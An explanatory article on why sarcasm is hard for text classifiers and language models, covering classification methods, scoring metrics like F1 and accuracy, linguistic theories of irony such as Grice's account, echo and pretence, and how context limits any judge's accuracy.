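# Why sarcasm is hard for text classifiers, and what the gap between models and people is worth as a research target

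## Sarcasm detection as a classification task

Sarcasm detection is a natural language processing task in which a program labels a piece of text as sarcastic or not sarcastic. The phrase "yeah right" shows why this is hard. It expresses agreement when someone answers a complaint about bureaucrats with "yeah right, I agree", but disbelief when someone says it in reply to a promise to be on time for once. A program that receives only the words "yeah right" cannot tell the two uses apart.

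The exchange about bureaucrats is real. In *Yeah Right* (2006), Tepperman, Traum and Narayanan collected 131 uses of "yeah right" from recorded telephone conversations and judged 30 sarcastic and 101 sincere. A remark is sarcastic, in the usual sense, if the speaker expects the listener to see that it is not the speaker's real opinion, and such remarks are usually critical.

### Classifiers and language models

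A text classifier is any program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes several ways to make one. A person can write rules by hand, for instance that a review is positive if it contains "love" without "don't" in front. These rules break easily, because words interact in more ways than anyone can list. The most common alternative is to collect texts that people have labelled and let an algorithm learn which properties of a text go with which label. Another is to describe the task in plain language to a large language model and ask it for the label.

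The simplest learned classifiers show the mechanism well. Logistic regression turns each text into a few numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total z into a probability:

P(sarcastic) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Suppose x₁ is 1 when the text contains a word of praise, x₂ is 1 when it mentions something unpleasant, and training has settled on weights of 1.0 and 1.5 and a constant of −2. "I love this song" gets z = −1 and a probability of sarcasm of 0.27. "I love sitting in traffic" gets z = 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the classifier flags only the remark about traffic. That cut-off is a convention, and raising it to 0.7 would make the classifier label both remarks sincere, with no change to its weights.

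Serious sarcasm classifiers now get their features from a pretrained language model instead of from people who pick them by hand. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word from the words so far. For example, after "so long and thanks for" it gives "all" a high probability and "of" a low one. In pretraining, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, developers feed the network billions of words of running text, have it predict each word in turn, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, after each wrong prediction. Some models, such as Google's BERT, instead learn to fill in a missing word from the text on both sides. Neither method requires people to label the text. Good predictions require knowledge of vocabulary and of the world, and the network learns a good deal of both. The training text also contains a great many sarcastic remarks, and Song, Gao and colleagues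 (2025) suggest in their survey, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, that this exposure might let a large model recognise subtle sarcastic cues.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled examples of one task. Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, fine-tuned several models, including Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023. They used 13,668 comments from Reddit's politics forum, each with the thread above it and the correct answer, "yes" or "no". They set aside a quarter of these to check progress during training, then tested the models on 3,406 further comments, because a network can score well on texts it has already seen by memorising them. For the Llama models, they froze the original parameters and trained a small added set, a method called low-rank adaptation that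 takes less computation. The best model could return only a label, so it could not be used as a chatbot.

Prompting uses a model without training it further. The user writes a request, and the model's continuation is the classification. Jurafsky and Martin date the shift to this method to 2019. Before then, people normally solved language problems by labelling data and training a classifier. *Small Wins Big* (2026), a comparison on mixed Hindi and English text, uses a prompt that describes the model as a sarcasm detector, gives it one sentence and limits the answer to "Sarcastic" or "Non-Sarcastic", with no explanation. This is zero-shot prompting, because the prompt contains no worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds a few texts with their correct labels.

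Prompting can fail because a model that has only been pretrained treats an instruction as more text to continue. When Gole and Miranskyy asked the original GPT-3 models of 2020 to classify comments "as sarcastic with yes or no", the models returned neither word for more than 95% of the comments. Later models do much better at this because developers also train them on large numbers of instructions paired with suitable responses. Results also vary with the wording of the prompt. *Small Wins Big* used a prompt found by trial and error, and Gole and Miranskyy do not claim that theirs is the best possible. A prompted score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a low score may be partly due to the prompt.

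### Scoring a classifier

Four measures recur in this literature, and an example with invented numbers helps explain them. In a set of 1,000 texts, 100 are sarcastic. A classifier flags 120 texts as sarcastic, 60 of them correctly. It has therefore missed 40 sarcastic texts, wrongly flagged 60 others and correctly left the remaining 840 unflagged.

Accuracy is the share of all texts that got the correct label: 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are sarcastic, 60 of 120, or 50%. Recall is the share of sarcastic texts that the classifier caught, 60 of 100, or 60%. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, their harmonic mean:

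F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6) ≈ 0.55

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 with high recall alone. If 100 of 1,000 texts are sarcastic, a classifier that flags every text has perfect recall but only 10% precision, and its F1 is 0.18.

A classifier that never flags anything is right about all 900 sincere texts, so its accuracy is also 90%, but its recall and F1 are both 0. Jurafsky and Martin make the same point with a pie company that searches a million tweets for the hundred about its pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate and useless. This can happen in real experiments too. One of the classifiers that Tepperman and colleagues built in 2006 used only the pitch, loudness and timing of the words "yeah right". Its accuracy was 0.69, but its F1 was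 0.00 because it caught none of the 30 sarcastic uses. Calling every use sincere would have given an accuracy of 0.77.

F1 also has a weakness, in that it depends on the share of sarcastic texts. Even if the invented classifier always catches 60% of sarcastic texts and wrongly flags about 7% of sincere ones, its F1 will change as the mix of texts changes.

| Share of sarcastic texts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | F1 if everything is flagged | Accuracy if nothing is flagged |
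|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 0.72 | 77% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 60% | 0.55 | 90% | 0.18 | 90% |
| 2% | 16% | 60% | 0.25 | 93% | 0.04 | 98% |

The classifier is the same in all three rows. As sarcasm gets rarer, its F1 falls from 0.72 to 0.25 while its accuracy rises. When 2% of the texts are sarcastic, five of every six that it flags are false alarms.

The share of sarcastic examples varies widely between research collections. Gole and Miranskyy list one of 690 television scenes, half of them sarcastic, and one of 6,135 English tweets, 21% of them sarcastic. Their own Reddit test set is half sarcastic, but it comes from a collection with 1.3 million sarcastic comments out of 533 million, or about 0.25%. That figure counts only comments whose authors added "/s", the usual mark for sarcasm on Reddit. The collection's makers estimate that another 2% are sarcastic but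 unmarked. Researchers choose the even splits. *AI understands you?*, an article in IBM's own magazine, reports that the makers of the television collection started with more than 6,000 samples, most of them not sarcastic, and cut them to fewer than 700 to get the balance.

On a test set where half the comments are sarcastic, a program that labels everything sarcastic gets an F1 of 0.67, which Gole and Miranskyy use as their baseline. Some of their prompted models did no better. With a setting that pushed the GPT-3 models towards "yes" or "no", the smallest labelled practically every comment sarcastic and scored 0.500 on accuracy and 0.666 on F1. The next two sizes up labelled none of them sarcastic, and each scored 0.500 on accuracy and 0.000 on F1. Reporting only accuracy would hide this difference, and reporting only F1 would make the smallest model look moderately capable.

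Papers do not all compute F1 in the same way. Unless stated otherwise, F1 is the score for the sarcastic class. Macro-F1 is the average of that score and the F1 for the sincere class. The classifier that flags nothing in the 1,000 invented texts has an F1 of 0 but a macro-F1 of 0.47. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) tested LLaMA 3-8B under all three treatments on the same collection of remarks. Its macro-F1 was 48.5% with no examples in the prompt, 46.7% with a few, and 70.9% after fine-tuning. The prompted scores are close to what a program can get without detecting any sarcasm. The model is also small by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

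Readers cannot compare two results without knowing which metric each one uses and what share of the texts was sarcastic. Even sources close to the research can confuse the metrics. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Don't you get it?!* (2026), a news item from May 2026, reports that a prompted GPT model in Gole and Miranskyy's work identified approximately 70 per cent of sarcastic comments, which would be its recall. In the paper, 0.70 is the accuracy of a 2023 version of GPT-4, and its F1 is 0.75. On a test set that is half sarcastic, those figures imply a recall of about 0.89 and false alarms on nearly half of the sincere comments, so most of the model's errors were sincere comments labelled as sarcastic.

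### What the task is for

The oldest practical reason to detect sarcasm is sentiment analysis, or opinion mining, in which a program sorts texts by whether the writer feels positively or negatively about something. Companies run it on reviews and social media posts for market research and to monitor their brands. Song and colleagues give the example "Great, another Monday!", which a naive program counts as positive because of "great". Each such error removes a complaint from the negative count and adds one to the positive count. Similarly, a filter for moderating online discussions that takes words literally will let through an insult phrased as a compliment.

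Chatbots are a newer reason to detect sarcasm. Andriy Miranskyy, the professor behind the Toronto study, told the university that the idea came from customer service, where a customer whose request has been open too long may turn sarcastic and a system that notices could change course. Because the fine-tuned model cannot hold a conversation, he suggests running it alongside the chatbot to warn it of sarcastic messages. IBM's article describes a Scottish company that was planning an automated phone support line and worried it would sound stupid to callers, whom the company described as very sarcastic. Tom Hebner, of the consulting firm designing the system, looked for a ready-made solution and did not find one. Both accounts describe worries, come from people with a project or product to promote, and give no figure for customers lost to missed sarcasm, so they are decent evidence that somebody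 wants sarcasm detected but weak evidence of how much it matters.

Even a high score on a research collection would not be enough for such users to judge whether a detector is ready. Xiyuan Gao, a sarcasm researcher at the University of Groningen whose system reached an F1 of 81%, told IBM that no single F1 score shows this. She would want to know how the detector handles different speaking styles and uncertainty. Real conversations also contain far less sarcasm than a balanced test set, which lowers precision, as the table above shows.

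Researchers also use sarcasm to test whether models understand what people mean by their words. This requires comparing models with people, and the gap is smaller than the task's reputation suggests. Gole and Miranskyy's best fine-tuned model reached an accuracy of 0.83 on the Reddit test set, matching the average of the five people the dataset's creators had tested, while the prompted GPT-4 was well below both. The models in that comparison date from 2023 and earlier. The remaining questions are whether people still do better than models on the same texts, by how much, and whether a gap of that size makes sarcasm worth working on.

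## Sarcasm as an openly false statement, and the cases that do not fit

A text classifier works from words, while a listener also has some idea of what the speaker knows and thinks. Theories of sarcasm mostly explain how listeners use that idea. The best-known theory treats a sarcastic remark as an openly false statement. For example, two people are walking through a downpour and one says "Lovely weather". Both can see that this is false, so the listener realises that the speaker cannot mean it and looks for some other point in the remark.

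The standard version comes from Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which is about conversation in general. Grice proposed that people talking to each other normally cooperate, each contributing what the conversation needs at that point, and that they follow more specific rules, which he called maxims. One of these is "Do not say what you believe to be false." A speaker who breaks it quietly may mislead the listener. A speaker can also break it blatantly, which Grice called flouting the maxim. The listener then has to explain why someone who is still cooperating, and plainly not trying to deceive anyone, would say such a thing. Usually the speaker wanted to convey something else, which Grice called an implicature.

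Grice's example of irony is "X is a fine friend", said after X, who had been close to the speaker, gave away one of the speaker's secrets to a business rival. The audience knows this. According to Grice, everyone present can see that the speaker does not believe the remark. Unless the remark is pointless, the speaker must be conveying some obviously related proposition, and the most obvious one is the negation, that X is not a fine friend.

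For the downpour, with p standing for "the weather is lovely", the account comes to four conditions:

1. The speaker says p.
2. The speaker believes that p is false.
3. The speaker presumes that the listener can see that p is false.
4. The speaker intends the listener to see this and to look past the words.

The listener then drops the literal reading. Under Grice's rule, the listener should replace it with "The weather is not lovely", but the listener already knew that, or the remark would not have been obviously false. The new information is the speaker's attitude, which might be annoyance at the rain or at the companion who insisted on a walk.

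### Mistakes, lies and sarcasm

A remark that fails any one of these conditions is not sarcasm. Suppose an office worker who has been in a windowless room since dawn says "Lovely weather" to a colleague who has just come in soaked. The office worker believes it, so the remark is a mistake. If someone looks out at the rain and says "Lovely weather here" on the phone to persuade a friend abroad to visit, the remark is a lie, because the speaker does not believe it and does not presume that the friend can see the rain. The last condition, which concerns intention, fails when a witness denies in court something that everyone present has just watched on film. The witness knows that nobody believes the denial but wants it on the record, and is not inviting anyone to look past it. This is a bald-faced lie.

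The phone caller and the sarcastic walker both say something they believe is false, and they may use the same words about the same rain. They differ in whether they expect the listener to recognize the falsehood, so most of the explanation depends on how obvious it is.

Whether a statement is obviously false depends on what the speaker and listener know about each other, not just on the sentence and the circumstances. In Grice's account of "X is a fine friend", the audience can see that the speaker does not believe the remark, and also knows that the speaker knows they can see it. Each of these conditions rules out a different reading of the remark.

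| What the listener believes | How the listener takes "Lovely weather" |
|---|---|
| The sun is out | A true remark |
| It is raining, and the speaker has not noticed | A mistake |
| It is raining, and the speaker knows but thinks the listener does not | A lie |
| It is raining, and the speaker knows that both of them know | A remark with some other point |

The words are the same in every row, and it is raining in all but one. The listener distinguishes a mistake, a lie and sarcasm by judging what the speaker believes and intends.

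The speaker can also be wrong about what the listener knows. A listener who has the curtains closed and has not heard the rain will take "Lovely weather" literally and end up with a false belief. The speaker has not lied, because they expected the listener to know it was raining. Afterwards, the speaker would call the remark sarcastic, but the listener would not.

Grice wrote that a listener must work out an implicature from the ordinary meaning of the words, who or what they refer to, the maxims, the context, and background knowledge. He added that both people must have access to all of this, and must know or assume that they both do. People now call such shared knowledge common ground. A stranger who reads the same two words on a screen may have none of the common ground that two people walking in the rain share.

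Grice allowed that a listener may grasp an implicature by intuition, without consciously going through these steps, so long as an argument could replace the intuition. The psychologist Raymond Gibbs found in 1986 that people do not necessarily take longer to understand "You're a fine friend" as irony than as a literal remark. This counts against the idea that people first work out the literal meaning, then reject it and start again, but not against Grice's claim about what a listener needs to know.

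### Openly false remarks that are not sarcastic

The four conditions are not enough for sarcasm, because some openly false remarks are not sarcastic. Grice himself put several other figures of speech under the same maxim. "You are the cream in my coffee" is a metaphor, used as a compliment. "Every nice girl loves a sailor" is an exaggeration. "He was a little intoxicated", said about a man who broke up all the furniture, is an understatement. *Pretence and Echo* (Popa-Wyatt, 2014), a philosopher's review of theories of irony, counts this as a basic fault of Grice's account. Because the same mechanism covers metaphor and exaggeration, it does not explain why the listener should settle on the opposite of the words in one case and on something quite different in another.

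Grice partly explained why listeners do not take every openly false statement to mean its opposite. The contradictory of "You are the cream in my coffee" is a truism, since nobody needs to hear that a person is not cream, so the listener looks for another meaning. This explanation fails for "Every nice girl loves a sailor". Its contradictory, "Not every nice girl loves a sailor", is true and worth saying, yet no listener takes the speaker to mean it. A single remark can also require the listener to interpret a metaphor and then reverse its meaning. Grice imagined someone who says "You are the cream in my coffee" and expects the hearer to get first to "You are my pride and joy" and then to "You are my bane". The hearer cannot tell from the open falsity of the words that the second step is needed.

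Grice later came up with a better counterexample to his own account, which Popa-Wyatt retells. Two people walking down a street see a car with a shattered window. One says, "Look, that car has all its windows intact." The other is baffled, and the speaker explains that this was an ironic way of pointing out the broken window. Both can see that the remark is false, and the speaker wants the other person to see it, yet the remark is merely odd. Similarly, saying that 2 + 2 = 5 isn't ironic. Grice concluded that the remark about the car fails as irony because it doesn't express a critical judgement or a hostile feeling such as contempt or indignation.

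This repair is incomplete. An owner furious about the window could say that the car has "all its windows intact" and still puzzle a passer-by. But if the owner has just spent ten minutes telling the passer-by how safe the street is, the passer-by can say the same words about the same car sarcastically. The anger has to be about something the listener can identify, and here it is the owner's boast. The main rivals to Grice's account are attempts to specify what the anger must be about.

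### Sarcastic remarks that are not false

A sarcastic speaker also need not say something false. "You certainly know a lot", said to someone who has been showing off, may be true, and the speaker may believe it while mocking the display. *Irony and relevance* (Sperber and Wilson, 1998) discusses a mother who looks at her child's filthy room and says "I love children who keep their rooms clean", which she does. One of Popa-Wyatt's examples is "Tim Henman is not the most charismatic tennis player in the world", said of a British player with devoted fans. The statement is true, and the speaker believes it and is not conveying the opposite.

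Many sarcastic remarks are not statements. A passenger says "Do you think we should stop for petrol?" to a driver who always keeps the tank full, or "Don't forget to use your indicator!" to one who has never forgotten. Someone hit in the face by a door says "Thanks a lot" to the person who let it swing. Questions, orders and thanks are neither true nor false, so no statement contradicts them. Over-polite requests are odder still, because the speaker wants what they ask for. "Might I possibly trouble you for a small corner of the duvet?" is both a request for some duvet and a complaint.

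Sometimes only part of a remark is sarcastic. In "the bank clerk helpfully shut the door in my face", the clerk did shut the door, and only "helpfully" is sarcastic. In another of Popa-Wyatt's examples, a speaker describes a hotel room that costs a thousand dollars a night and adds that guests of course get half a bottle of Australian champagne and breakfast. All of this is true, and the speaker is mocking the suggestion that these extras make the room good value.

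The philosopher of language Elisabeth Camp tries to defend the idea that sarcasm reverses meaning by broadening what can be reversed. In work from 2012 that Popa-Wyatt discusses, Camp argued that sarcasm can invert a statement, the meaning of a word or phrase, an implication, or a whole speech act such as a question. *Sarcasm in Conversational Action* describes how the effects vary with the target, from the clear "You sure know a lot" to remarks like "How old did you say you were?", which plainly imply something unkind without settling what. This account covers far more cases than Grice's rule does, but it makes "inversion" vague. The petrol question has no obvious opposite, and Popa-Wyatt points out that the passenger is ridiculing a habit that would make the question sensible. The linguist Rachel Giora has loosened the idea further. According to the encyclopedia entry *Irony*, she has described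 the relation between the stated and the intended message as indirect negation, contrast, or a poor fit with the context.

These examples challenge the idea that sarcasm must be false more than the idea that it must be obvious. The mother expects her child to see that she is not offering praise, and the passenger expects the driver to see that she does not want an answer about petrol. In each case, the speaker assumes the listener can tell that the words are not meant in the usual way. If she is wrong, the remark misfires, just as "Lovely weather" does behind closed curtains.

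### Echo, pretence and allusion

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed in 1981 that an ironic speaker repeats a thought to reject it. They called this the mention theory, after the difference between using a sentence to say something and mentioning it, as a person does when quoting, and it later became known as the echoic theory. In the downpour, the speaker echoes what a forecaster promised, or what both walkers hoped for that morning, and makes clear how silly it now looks.

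Sperber and Wilson use "echo" broadly. If someone promises to be ready at five at the latest, a sceptical friend can echo the words ("Sure, you'll be ready at five"), a thought the person might have had ("You mean at five tomorrow?") or a general standard ("It's a great virtue to be on time!"). "Oh great", said when things have gone wrong, echoes the universal wish for things to go well.

One objection to so broad a notion is that every remark echoes something. Sperber and Wilson answer that most remarks have nothing suitable to echo, and that even when there is something, listeners accept an echoic reading only if it gives the remark a point. When Mary asks for the salt in the same words that Peter used a few minutes earlier, she just wants the salt. Speakers can always echo standards and wishes, but they can echo an unfavourable expectation only if someone held it. If Peter predicted that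 John would go out in the first round of a tennis tournament and John reaches the semi-final, Mary can tell Peter, "John was certainly knocked out early." According to their account, the same remark falls flat if nobody predicted or wanted an early exit, even though it meets all of Grice's conditions.

Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, gave people a reading comprehension test made of short anecdotes. Each anecdote met the traditional criterion for irony because it contained a remark whose literal meaning was the opposite of what the speaker thought. The experimenters could include or leave out earlier material for the remark to echo. Under the mention theory, irony requires such material, whereas the traditional theory gives no reason for it to matter. The results favoured the mention theory. This is good evidence that open falsity alone does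 not explain sarcasm, but it is weaker evidence for echo in particular, because any theory on which sarcasm needs a target would predict much the same result.

Sarcastic remarks that are true are somewhat hard for the echoic theory to explain. The mother in the messy room does love tidy children, so she can hardly be rejecting that thought. Sperber and Wilson reply that she is echoing the assumption that her remark would be relevant, as it would be if the room were clean and she were sincerely praising the child. This reply is consistent, but it means she may be echoing a thought that nobody in the room ever had.

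Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig were also dissatisfied with Grice's account, but they built their pretence theory on his remark that an ironic speaker has said something "or has made as if to say" it. They proposed the theory in 1984, in a comment on the mention theory and its test. In *On the pretense theory of irony*, the ironic speaker pretends to be an injudicious person talking to an uninitiated audience, and intends the real audience to discover the pretence. The walker in the downpour pretends to be someone foolish enough to call the weather lovely, talking to someone foolish enough to agree. A companion who recognises the pretence also sees what the walker thinks of such people.

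Pretence theory handles questions, thanks and orders well, because a person can pretend to ask or to thank as well as to assert. It has trouble with the example of the car with the broken window, where the speaker also pretends to say something absurd but isn't being ironic. To exclude such cases, the speaker must be pretending to hold a view worth mocking, and one that someone has held or is likely to hold, which sounds a lot like an echo. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, notes that some writers have found the two theories impossible to tell apart and that others have combined them. Popa-Wyatt combines them by proposing that a speaker who pretends to hold one thought, which may be a caricature, echoes another that is real or at least possible. The walker pretends to be delighted with the weather and so echoes the companion's milder claim that it would probably stay dry.

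The third rival theory came from the psychologists Sachi Kumon-Nakamura, Sam Glucksberg and Mary Brown, who proposed in 1995 that an ironic remark alludes to an expectation, norm or earlier remark that events have violated, and is pragmatically insincere. Insincerity covers more than falsity, because a speaker can also thank someone without feeling grateful or ask a question without wanting the answer. In their experiments, which used four types of speech act, people noticed both allusion and insincerity far more often in remarks intended ironically than in literal ones. People were also more likely to use over-polite requests ironically than under-polite ones. *A developmental test of theoretical perspectives on the understanding of verbal irony* (2000) found that 8-year-olds, like adults, could recognise both the allusion and the insincerity in ironic speech.

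These findings show that the two features usually accompany irony, but not that irony requires them. The mother's sincere remark about tidy children is a problem for that stronger claim too. Later experiments tested the conditions that various theories treat as necessary for irony. They confirmed that irony must allude to a violated expectation, but not that it must be insincere, because readers could understand sincere comments as ironic.

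### Whether any condition is necessary

In most of these experiments, the researcher writes the scenes, so the researcher's idea of irony shapes what readers see. In *Investigating The Necessary Components of a Sarcastic Context*, John Campbell, a psychologist at the University of Western Ontario, had participants write the contexts instead. Campbell chose statements that people did not rate as sarcastic on their own, then asked some participants to invent a context that made each statement sarcastic and others to invent one that only made it meaningful. Campbell could then check whether the sarcastic contexts contained the ingredients that theorists call necessary, such as a failed expectation.

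On average, the two kinds of context differed in those ingredients, but Katz and Campbell (2012), in *Are There Necessary Conditions for Inducing a Sense of Sarcastic Irony?*, concluded that no single ingredient is required. They favour a "constraint satisfaction" model, in which the listener weighs much information at once, for and against a sarcastic reading, and settles on the reading with the most support. The model resembles the logistic regression classifier described earlier in this respect.

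Someone who believes that sarcasm must echo or allude to an expectation could answer that there is always one available, because people generally expect others to be decent and things to go well, even when the context doesn't mention it. This may be right, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because no context could lack such an expectation. The conflict with the experiments that found allusion necessary may also arise from differences in what researchers count as an allusion.

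The dispute has limited practical importance for recognising sarcasm, because all sides accept that failed expectations, insincerity and open falsity make a sarcastic reading more likely. They disagree about whether any of the three is necessary.

### Why sarcasm usually praises

People often make remarks like "Nice shirt" about an ugly shirt, but they rarely say "That's an ugly shirt" about a beautiful one, and listeners find the second kind harder to recognise as irony. Clark and Gerrig called this the asymmetry of affect. The idea that sarcasm reverses the literal meaning does not explain the asymmetry, because reversing a negative remark is no harder than reversing a positive one.

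Expectations explain much of why ironic blame phrased as praise is more common than ironic praise phrased as blame. People generally hope that shirts will look nice, friends will be loyal and the weather will be fine, so when things turn out badly there is a disappointed hope to echo or allude to. Ironic praise phrased as blame needs somebody who expected the worst, as with John and his tennis tournament. Roger Kreuz and Sam Glucksberg tested this idea in 1989 with written scenes that set up positive or negative expectations. Matthews, Hancock and Dunham (2006), in *The Roles of Politeness and Humor in the Asymmetry of Affect*, review that experiment and later ones and report that the results generally confirmed the idea for understanding irony, and to a lesser extent for producing it.

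People still make fewer ironic remarks after a happy event than after a disappointment, even when the scene contains a specific negative expectation that the happy event violates. Politeness and humour are two further explanations for this asymmetry. An ironic "nice shirt" might soften a criticism by putting it in kind words, whereas an ironic "ugly shirt" spoils a compliment.

Matthews and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had compared ironic criticism only with blunt criticism, although a speaker can also say nothing. They gave 31 psychology students eight scenes to imagine. In one, a friend named Dave, one of the best players on the university hockey team, wins a chance to shoot a puck from centre ice for $100 and misses badly. The students rated how polite it would be, from 1 to 7, to say "Great shot, Dave", to say "Wow, Dave, you suck", or to say nothing. Other students got versions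 that invited a compliment, such as one where Dave has never skated but scores.

After the miss, the sarcastic "Great shot" averaged 3.53 and the blunt insult 3.30, a negligible difference. Silence averaged 5.13, so someone who mainly wanted to be polite would have said nothing. After the goal, sincere praise averaged 6.16, silence 3.78 and the ironic "you suck" 2.91. Politeness therefore gives people a reason to avoid ironic praise like "you suck", but no reason to be sarcastic. In further experiments, students chose among the replies. Humour was a significant factor in whether they chose the ironic one, but politeness was not. The participants were students imagining their friends in a written exercise, so the size of these effects in real conversation is uncertain.

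One result from the same study is slight evidence against explanations that rest on specific expectations. Half the scenes violated what the reader had learned about the character and half fulfilled it, but in the pilot data this made no difference to any measure. General standards may be enough, since missing the goal is a disappointment whether or not Dave can skate.

### Sarcasm and other verbal irony

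Most of these theories concern verbal irony, the wider class of remarks whose speakers openly do not mean what they say. Sarcasm is the cutting kind, usually aimed at a person or thing. The tournament remark is ironic, but it praises John and at most teases Peter. Sperber and Wilson discuss a woman, Kyoko, whose husband has falsified his travel expenses to buy her a present. She tells him, "You're so naughty." She is affectionately echoing a criticism that other people could fairly make, so it would be strange to call her remark sarcasm.

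No sharp line separates irony from plain speech. Sperber and Wilson point to Alice's remark to Humpty Dumpty in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, "You seem very clever at explaining words, Sir", which mixes awe and bafflement with a touch of irony. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Mark Antony repeats that Brutus is an honourable man, more ironically each time, and the line does not become ironic at any single repetition. Sperber and Wilson take such cases as support for their theory that irony expresses an attitude, because attitudes come in degrees, which a simple reversal of meaning would not allow.

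Some ironic phrases have also become idioms. "Fat chance" now means that something is unlikely, and can hardly be used literally. Sperber and Wilson compare it to a dead metaphor, which the listener understands by routine, without having to find an echo. "Yeah right" has not become fixed in this way, since most of the uses that Tepperman and colleagues collected were sincere.

Writers also use "irony" and "sarcasm" differently. Popa-Wyatt calls the bank clerk's "helpfully" irony, and Camp calls it sarcasm. Katz and Campbell write of "sarcastic irony". A reader who compares their results has to look at the examples each used. Situational irony, such as a fire station burning down, is separate because it has no speaker.

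### What the listener has to work out

The theories differ most usefully in the task that they set the listener. For the downpour, the tasks look like this.

| Theory | What the listener must find | In the case of "Lovely weather" |
|---|---|---|
| Openly false statement | What the speaker believes, and that the speaker expects the listener to know it | The speaker knows that it is pouring and knows that the listener knows |
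| Echo | A thought, hope or standard that the speaker is repeating, and the speaker's rejection of it | Somebody promised or hoped for sunshine, and the speaker finds that laughable |
| Pretence | The character that the speaker is playing, and what the speaker thinks of that character | The speaker is playing a fool who enjoys the soaking |
| Allusion and insincerity | An expectation that has failed, and the insincerity of the speech act | The walk should have been pleasant, and the praise is not real |
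| Constraint satisfaction | The reading that the available cues support best | Praise, heavy rain and wet clothes together favour sarcasm |

Echo and pretence both require the listener to recognise an attitude as well as a belief. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, argue that people do this using epistemic vigilance, the same abilities that they use to avoid false information. A vigilant listener checks whether a claim is believable and whether its source is trustworthy. An ironic speaker invites the listener to make these checks, and the speaker's own view of the claim is part of the message.

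The constraint satisfaction model requires the least reasoning about the speaker's mind. Cues about the speaker's beliefs may be among the strongest, but a listener can sometimes interpret a remark correctly from just a stock phrase, or a word of praise next to something unpleasant.

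## What the words leave out: context, shared knowledge and tone

A sincere writer could often have used exactly the same words as a sarcastic one, and then skill with language cannot tell them apart. If 100 people each write "Great, another meeting" to a colleague, 70 sarcastically and 30 because they are pleased, a judge who sees only those three words has no grounds for answering differently from one case to the next. The best policy is to answer "sarcastic" every time, which is right 70 times. Answering "sarcastic" at random in 70% of cases would be right only about 58 times.

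Now suppose the judge also knows which writers hate meetings. Sixty of them do, and 57 of those are being sarcastic. Of the other 40, only 13 are being sarcastic. The best judge now answers "sarcastic" for the 60 and "sincere" for the 40, and is right 57 + 27 = 84 times. The improvement comes entirely from knowing one fact about each writer, and only further facts could remove the remaining 16 errors.

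### The ceiling

The 70 and the 84 are ceilings, meaning the best scores that any judge could reach with the given input and labels. In general, if x is what the judge sees, p(x) is the share of cases in which the judge sees it, and s(x) is the share of those cases that are sarcastic, then

ceiling for accuracy = sum over all x of p(x) × max(s(x), 1 − s(x))

For the judge who knows about the meetings, expected accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.675 = 0.84. The formula is the same for people and models. A professor of linguistics who knows nothing about the writers can expect 70%, and so can a language model of any size. Training can bring a model up to 70% by teaching it that most people who write "Great, another meeting" are being sarcastic, but only more input can take it higher. Wrong or disputed labels lower the ceiling further.

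Tepperman and colleagues collected recordings of "yeah right", and a judge who has only those two words can do no better than call every use sincere.

Extra information does not always raise the ceiling. If 45 of the 60 meeting-haters and 25 of the other 40 were sarcastic, knowing who hates meetings would help the judge estimate the odds of sarcasm, but "sarcastic" would still be the best answer for both groups and the score would stay at 70. Extra information cannot lower the ceiling, because a judge can ignore it, but a real judge may use it badly and score lower than before.

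Nobody can calculate the ceiling on accuracy from text alone for an ordinary collection of comments, because almost every comment occurs only once. Human accuracy is not a substitute, since people make mistakes that a better judge would avoid with the same input. Researchers can instead give people or models something that the text leaves out and see whether their answers improve.

### The preceding conversation

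In *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014) measured how often readers want more than a comment's text. Three undergraduates read 3,020 Reddit comments about politics, religion and technology, and marked the sentences they thought were meant ironically. The researchers treat irony and sarcasm as roughly the same. An annotator who was unsure could ask to see the discussion thread or the web page under discussion, but had to guess first.

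On average, annotators asked to see the context for 30% of the comments, though one asked for 12% and another for 56%. After seeing it, they reversed about a quarter of their guesses, usually from ironic to sincere. The odds of a request were about 4.5 times as high for comments that at least one annotator finally labelled ironic as for other comments.

Wallace and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on word counts and punctuation. It reached an F1 of only 0.38 and relied most on the exclamation mark and the words "yeah", "guys", "oh" and "shocked". The odds of an error were about 2.6 times as high on comments for which somebody had asked for context, after allowing for whether the comment was ironic. This is good evidence that people and the classifier had trouble with the same comments. It is weaker evidence for the claim in the title, because subtlety alone can make a comment hard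 for both, and the researchers did not test whether giving the classifier the context fixed its errors.

*A Report on the 2020 Sarcasm Detection Shared Task* (Ghosh, Vajpayee and Muresan, 2020) describes a competition in which teams trained classifiers on about 4,400 Reddit comments and 5,000 tweets, each a reply with at least two earlier messages above it. The organizers scored entries by macro-F1 on two test sets, each with 1,800 replies, half of them sarcastic. In one thread, which starts with the seizure of a boatload of cocaine, someone remarks that people think five tonnes is not a lot, and the reply is "Man, I've seen more than that on a Friday night!" Without the earlier messages, a reader can't tell what "that" refers to.

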